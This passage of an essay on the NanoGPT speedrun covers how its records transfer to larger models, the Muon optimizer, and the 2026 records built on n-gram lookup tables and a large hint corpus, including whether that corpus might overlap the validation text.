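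The step from 67.8 to 67.6 seconds depends on the tokenizer. During validation, the program rules out tokens that cannot follow the current one, presumably because GPT-2's tokenizer would have split the text differently. For example, if the tokenizer always encodes a certain string as one token, two shorter tokens that spell the same string never appear in a row. Ruling out such tokens improves the score without teaching the model anything more about English.

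Such changes are easy to spot and save little time. Learning rates, window sizes and schedules may also work especially well for FineWeb or this model size, but this is much harder to tell from a list of records.

### Evidence from larger models

A common objection is that methods tuned on a 124-million-parameter model will not help with large ones. Jordan partly agrees and expects methods that impose extra structure on the model, such as the cap on scores, to scale badly. METR (2026) warned in April that training at this size probably differs greatly from training models with more than 100 billion parameters.

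Jordan's October 2024 run at 1.5 billion parameters gives some idea of how much of the speedup carries over to a larger model. It matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag at 2.5 times lower cost than Karpathy's version. On the small model, the code from that time was 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the baseline. Most of the gain carried over, though the large-model comparison is based on HellaSwag and the small-model comparison on validation loss.

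The repository also has a track for a model of about 350 million parameters, with a target loss of 2.92. Karpathy's baseline there takes 5.8 hours. In January 2025 Jordan scaled up the small model's recipe and reached the target in 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold speedup, compared with 15-fold on the small model. Not every change transferred to the larger model, and a record in April 2025 removed the 8-bit output layer.

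There is less evidence about the later records. ClassicLarry tested the 99-second model of January 2026 on 1,000 HellaSwag questions, and it got 32.5% right. Karpathy's 45-minute model scored 29.9%, so the faster recipe had not lowered the loss by weakening this ability, at least in a small model.

Karpathy has used speedrun methods in nanochat, a program for training a small chatbot from scratch. In January 2026 he said that a nanochat model can beat the largest GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training, for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train the original. Gundlach estimates that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 11 in this drop. That leaves a factor of more than 50 for better methods and data. Karpathy says that many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun, but he doesn't say how much they saved. Some settings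 also had to change; in February he doubled the batch size because the old one had been tuned on a smaller model.

Muon has spread furthest of these changes. In the data-limited Slowrun contest, the organizer, Q Labs, also found it better than AdamW and two other optimizers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a variant to train Kimi K2, a 2025 model with a trillion parameters. PyTorch now includes Muon, with an option from Moonshot that multiplies the update to an A × B matrix by 0.2√max(A, B). The entries of an orthogonalized matrix have a typical size of 1/√max(A, B), so the scaled entries are typically about 0.2 for any matrix shape, close to a typical AdamW update. Developers can therefore keep the learning rate they tuned for AdamW.

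Moonshot's choice shows that Muon works in very large models, but how much compute it saves in them is disputed. In Moonshot's own experiments, Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) tuned each optimizer separately and found a much smaller advantage for optimizers like Muon, which fell from about 1.4 times AdamW's speed at 100 million parameters to only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Jordan's baselines on the speedrun's step track imply a factor of 1.6 to 1.7. Less careful tuning of AdamW may explain some of that difference. If the advantage keeps shrinking as models grow, the speedrun greatly overstates what Muon saves in a large model.

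## N-gram tables and text lookup in the records of autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, two entries cut the time-track record from 67.6 seconds to 6.7. Both rely on an n-gram table, which stores information about each short sequence of n tokens for the model to look up. An entry with a much smaller table had set a record in January.

| Record | Time before and after | What the table stores | Size |
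|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 104.9 s to 99.3 s | A learned vector for each pair of tokens | 251,520 rows |
| September 2026 | 67.6 s to 39.9 s | A learned vector for each n-gram | 84.6 million rows |
| October 2026 | 39.9 s to 6.7 s | The tokens that most often follow each n-gram | Built from 37 billion tokens |

### A learned vector for each pair of tokens

The January entry, by ClassicLarry, is a bigram hash embedding. A bigram is a pair of neighboring tokens, and a hash is a formula that turns the pair into a row number:

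row = ((36,313 × current token) XOR (27,191 × previous token)) mod 251,519

XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Mod takes the remainder after division. In GPT-2's vocabulary, " New" is token 968 and " York" is token 1971, so the model looks up row 37,704 whenever " York" follows " New".

There are about 2.5 billion possible pairs, so about 10,000 pairs share each row. But most pairs rarely occur in real text, and ClassicLarry judged that harmful collisions would be rare. The rows start at zero, and a row shared by several common pairs can stay close to zero if their updates conflict.

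Each layer of the model then adds the pair's vector to its input:

x ← x + a × (vector of the current token) + b × (vector of the pair)

The weights a and b are single numbers that the model learns separately for each layer. ClassicLarry also tried more elaborate designs with gates, but plain addition worked better.

At 768 numbers per row, the table adds about 193 million parameters, more than the smallest GPT-2 has in total. Looking up a row and adding it in 12 layers takes fewer than 20,000 arithmetic operations per token, which is negligible compared with the about 250 million that a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 needs to process a token. With the table, the model no longer has to use its attention layers to detect that " York" came after " New".

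The table slows training mainly through communication between the eight GPUs, which train on different text and have to combine their gradients for the table after each batch. The program updates its embedding tables only on every second step, and early in the run those steps took 37 milliseconds, compared with 31 for the others. The table still saved 5.1 seconds, and the entry saved another half second by fixing an error that an earlier record had introduced.

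The loss dropped so much that ClassicLarry worried the program was leaking the next token to the model. To check, ClassicLarry replaced the training text with random numbers. The loss stayed at about 10.8, the score for guessing evenly among all tokens. A leak might have lowered the loss even on random numbers.

ClassicLarry tried using three-token sequences, which didn't help, but warned against reading much into that because a different implementation might work. The September record used a different implementation of three-token sequences.

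### A table of 84.6 million rows

Deven Pietrzak's September entry cut the record by 40.9%, a larger percentage than any earlier entry. Its table has 336 times as many rows as January's. Each row holds 768 numbers, so the table has about 65 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as the smallest GPT-2. Even the contest's old limit of 124 million active parameters might have allowed this, since the model uses only the rows it looks up for each token.

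Ordinary training would be impossible for a table this large. At two bytes per number, the table takes up 130 gigabytes, and a full set of gradients would take up another 130 on every GPU, but an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. However, a batch produces gradients only for the rows it uses. If a batch holds 500,000 tokens and each looks up one row, at least 99.4% of the table needs no change. With sparse updates, the GPUs exchange and apply gradients only for the rows in use, which in this example come to less than 0.8 gigabytes.

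Sparse updates had brought little benefit with the small table. In the discussion of ClassicLarry's entry, the contestant shenberg described a version in which each GPU sends only the rows it has used to the GPU responsible for updating them. The bookkeeping took longer than the exchange it replaced, and even after some improvement the run was 0.2 seconds slower than before. A later entry with sparse exchange and faster loading saved 0.3 seconds. Each batch uses a smaller share of a larger table, so sparse updates save more as the table grows.

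Pietrzak also used sampled softmax early in training. Softmax is the step that turns the model's scores into probabilities, and it normally needs a score for every token in the vocabulary. If z is the score of the correct token, the loss is:

loss = −z + ln(sum of e^score over all 50,257 tokens)

Sampled softmax estimates the sum from the correct token and a random selection of wrong ones. In the simplest version, the program draws k wrong tokens, adds up e^score for them and multiplies the result by 50,256/k. With k = 4,000, the output layer does about 92% less work. The estimate is noisy, but the noise matters less early in training, when the model is still learning coarse facts such as which tokens are common. The final validation still needs every score, because the rules require a probability for every possible next token.

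The rest of the entry combined several changes:

- 8-bit arithmetic throughout the MLP, in both the forward pass, which makes predictions, and the backward pass, which computes gradients
- a set of optimizer methods called ANVIL
- fewer layers, and attention vectors of different widths
- a recording of the GPU instructions for a whole training step, which the GPUs replay without waiting for the processor to issue each one

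Brunborg's list of records gives a single time for all the changes together, which makes it hard to tell how much of the 27.7 seconds came from the table. The changes probably also depend on one another. ClassicLarry had suggested in January that a model with a good lookup table might need fewer layers, and Pietrzak's model has fewer.

### Hints from 37 billion tokens

The rows of a learned table still need repeated training. If a run trains on half a billion tokens and each looks up one row, an average row in Pietrzak's table gets about six updates, and the rows for rare sequences get one or none. Brunborg argues that this need for repetition is a general weakness of language models and cites three studies. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that models answer a question less well when fewer training documents contain the relevant facts. Chang and colleagues found in 2024 that a model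 learns very little from seeing a fact once and then forgets most of what it learned. Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely memorize text that appears only once.

Counting doesn't have this problem, because one occurrence is enough to record what came next. Brunborg's October entry puts the machine's ordinary processors (CPUs) to work on this, since they had been mostly idle while the GPUs trained. The method has three steps:

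1. The CPUs go through a large body of text, the hint corpus, and build a table of which tokens follow each n-gram.
2. At each position in the text, the program looks up the preceding tokens and gives the model the most common next tokens as hints.
3. During training, the model learns how much to trust the hints.

Long n-grams seldom have a match in the table, but when they do, the hint is usually right. Many words could follow "do we not", but "If you prick us, do we not" is almost certainly a quotation from *The Merchant of Venice*, where the next word is "bleed".

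The loss depends heavily on how much probability the model gives the hinted token. Suppose a certain kind of hint is right 97% of the time, and that when it is wrong, picking out the correct token among the others adds another 4 to the loss. The average loss on these tokens is 0.81 if the model gives the hinted token a probability of 50%, and about 0.25 at 97%. At 99.9%, it rises again to 0.33 because the rare misses produce a much larger loss.

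The validation text includes passages from *Moby-Dick*, *The Merchant of Venice*, the Book of Revelation and a NASA explanation of the Van Allen radiation belts. Each passage appears one to five times in the hint corpus. Brunborg reports that a model trained without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 on these passages, while the record model has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. The model without hints therefore typically gives the correct token a probability of 1% to 3%, compared with 83% to 97% for the record model.

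These are striking examples, but Brunborg says that most of the gain comes from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

A simple sum shows why hints shorten training so much. If a tenth of the tokens cost only 0.1 each, the others can average

(3.28 − 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 3.63

and the model still reaches the target. That is a worse score than the 3.50 of OpenAI's small GPT-2, though the two averages cover different tokens. How much this helps depends on what the hinted tokens would have cost anyway. If they would have averaged 3.5, the model could stop training at an unhinted loss of 3.62 on the whole text. If they were easy phrases that would have averaged 1.0, it would have to reach 3.37.

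Even the smaller allowance corresponds to a lot of training time, since doubling the length of Thomas's FineWeb-Edu run lowered its loss by only 0.03. Brunborg's entry is six times faster than Pietrzak's, a larger speedup than all the records from January 2025 to September 2026 combined.

### Where the hint corpus comes from

Brunborg describes the table as built from the training data, but 37 billion tokens is more than three and a half times the 10B sample. Unless the total counts some text more than once, most of it must come from elsewhere. The most likely source is a larger sample of FineWeb. According to *NanoGPT Speedrun*, an AI-written guide to the repository, the repository's data scripts can prepare either a 10-billion-token or a 100-billion-token version.

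If the hint corpus does come from the 100-billion-token sample, it needs careful filtering, because that sample includes the whole 10B sample and therefore the documents in the speedrun's validation shard. A table built from those documents would contain the text used for testing. ClassicLarry's check with random numbers would not detect this, since random sequences match nothing in the table. Brunborg found that most of the gain comes from common phrases, which suggests that the corpus did not contain many validation documents, because they would have produced long, nearly certain hints throughout. Searching the hint corpus for the validation documents would show whether any were included.

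FineWeb still contains copies of some pages from different crawls, up to 96 of each, and these could legitimately help. The hint corpus is about 1/400 of the original 15 trillion tokens. If a page survived in all 96 crawls, a random sample of that size would have about a one-in-five chance of containing at least one copy, and most pages appear in far fewer crawls. This estimate, inferred from the sampling rate rather than measured, suggests that repeated crawls account for only a small part of the gain.

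The literary passages must instead have spread by being quoted on many different pages. A passage that appears one to five times in 1/400 of FineWeb probably appears between several hundred and 2,000 times in the whole dataset, far more often than a single page could. FineWeb's deduplication compares whole documents, so it leaves a shared quotation in place when the surrounding text differs.

How to interpret the 6.7 seconds also depends on whether it includes the time the CPUs take to build the table. Brunborg's emphasis on idle CPUs and on building the corpus quickly suggests that they build at least part of it during the run. To build all of it in 6.7 seconds, the CPUs would have to process about 5.5 billion tokens per second. On a server with 200 processor cores, that is about 28 million per core each second, which is demanding but perhaps possible with a very simple table. If the program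 builds the table beforehand, the official time leaves out a large part of the computation.

### What the 6.7-second record measures

Brunborg presents the run as a world record. The maintainers of Jordan's repository decide whether to merge it as an official record, but the larger question is whether it measures the same thing as earlier records.

There is a good case that n-gram hints belong in the contest. A model with hints can still be the valid probability model that the rules require, since each prediction depends only on earlier tokens and a table fixed in advance. Counting what follows each n-gram is a form of learning from data, and people built language models that way long before neural networks were good enough to replace them. In late 2025, Jordan described the goal of the contest as finding the fastest way "to use 8 NVIDIA H100 GPUs to train a language model". The CPUs are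 part of the same machine, so using them is a real improvement if they were idle before.

An earlier version of Jordan's front page describes the task as training a neural network to the target loss. The October model contains a neural network, but the network alone would presumably miss the target by a wide margin. The model depends on the table for every prediction, and the corpus behind the table takes up 74 gigabytes at two bytes per token, about 300 times the size of the weights of Karpathy's baseline.

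The table also generalizes poorly. Changing "prick" to "pinch" in the line from Shakespeare removes the long match, but a network that has learned the line may still recognize it.

The size of the corpus is a more serious problem. Brunborg's entry draws on about 50 times as much text as the January 2025 record and nearly four times as much as the llm.c baseline. The network may train on very little of it, but the 6.7 seconds don't show that it learns more efficiently from a fixed dataset. Using a second corpus also undermines the purpose of the rule against changing the token streams, even if the streams stay the same.

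A version limited to the 10B sample would be easier to compare with earlier records. It would lose many of the rare passages but might keep much of the speedup, since common phrases appear often enough in 10 billion tokens.

The effect on research is harder to judge. METR considers public contests like this one especially useful evidence about AI research when the task resembles real work, such as training a language model. Lookup tables have a place in that work, and ClassicLarry got the idea for the January entry partly from discussions of Engram, a lookup method from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. But a large model trained on trillions of tokens has already seen *Moby-Dick* many times and can recite parts of it, so hints about such passages would help it much less than they help a small model after a few seconds of training.

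Tests on other tasks would help show what the network has learned. The HellaSwag score of ClassicLarry's January model is weak evidence about the October model, which relies far more on its table. Running the October model on HellaSwag and on the validation text, with and without the hints, would show how much its performance depends on lookup.
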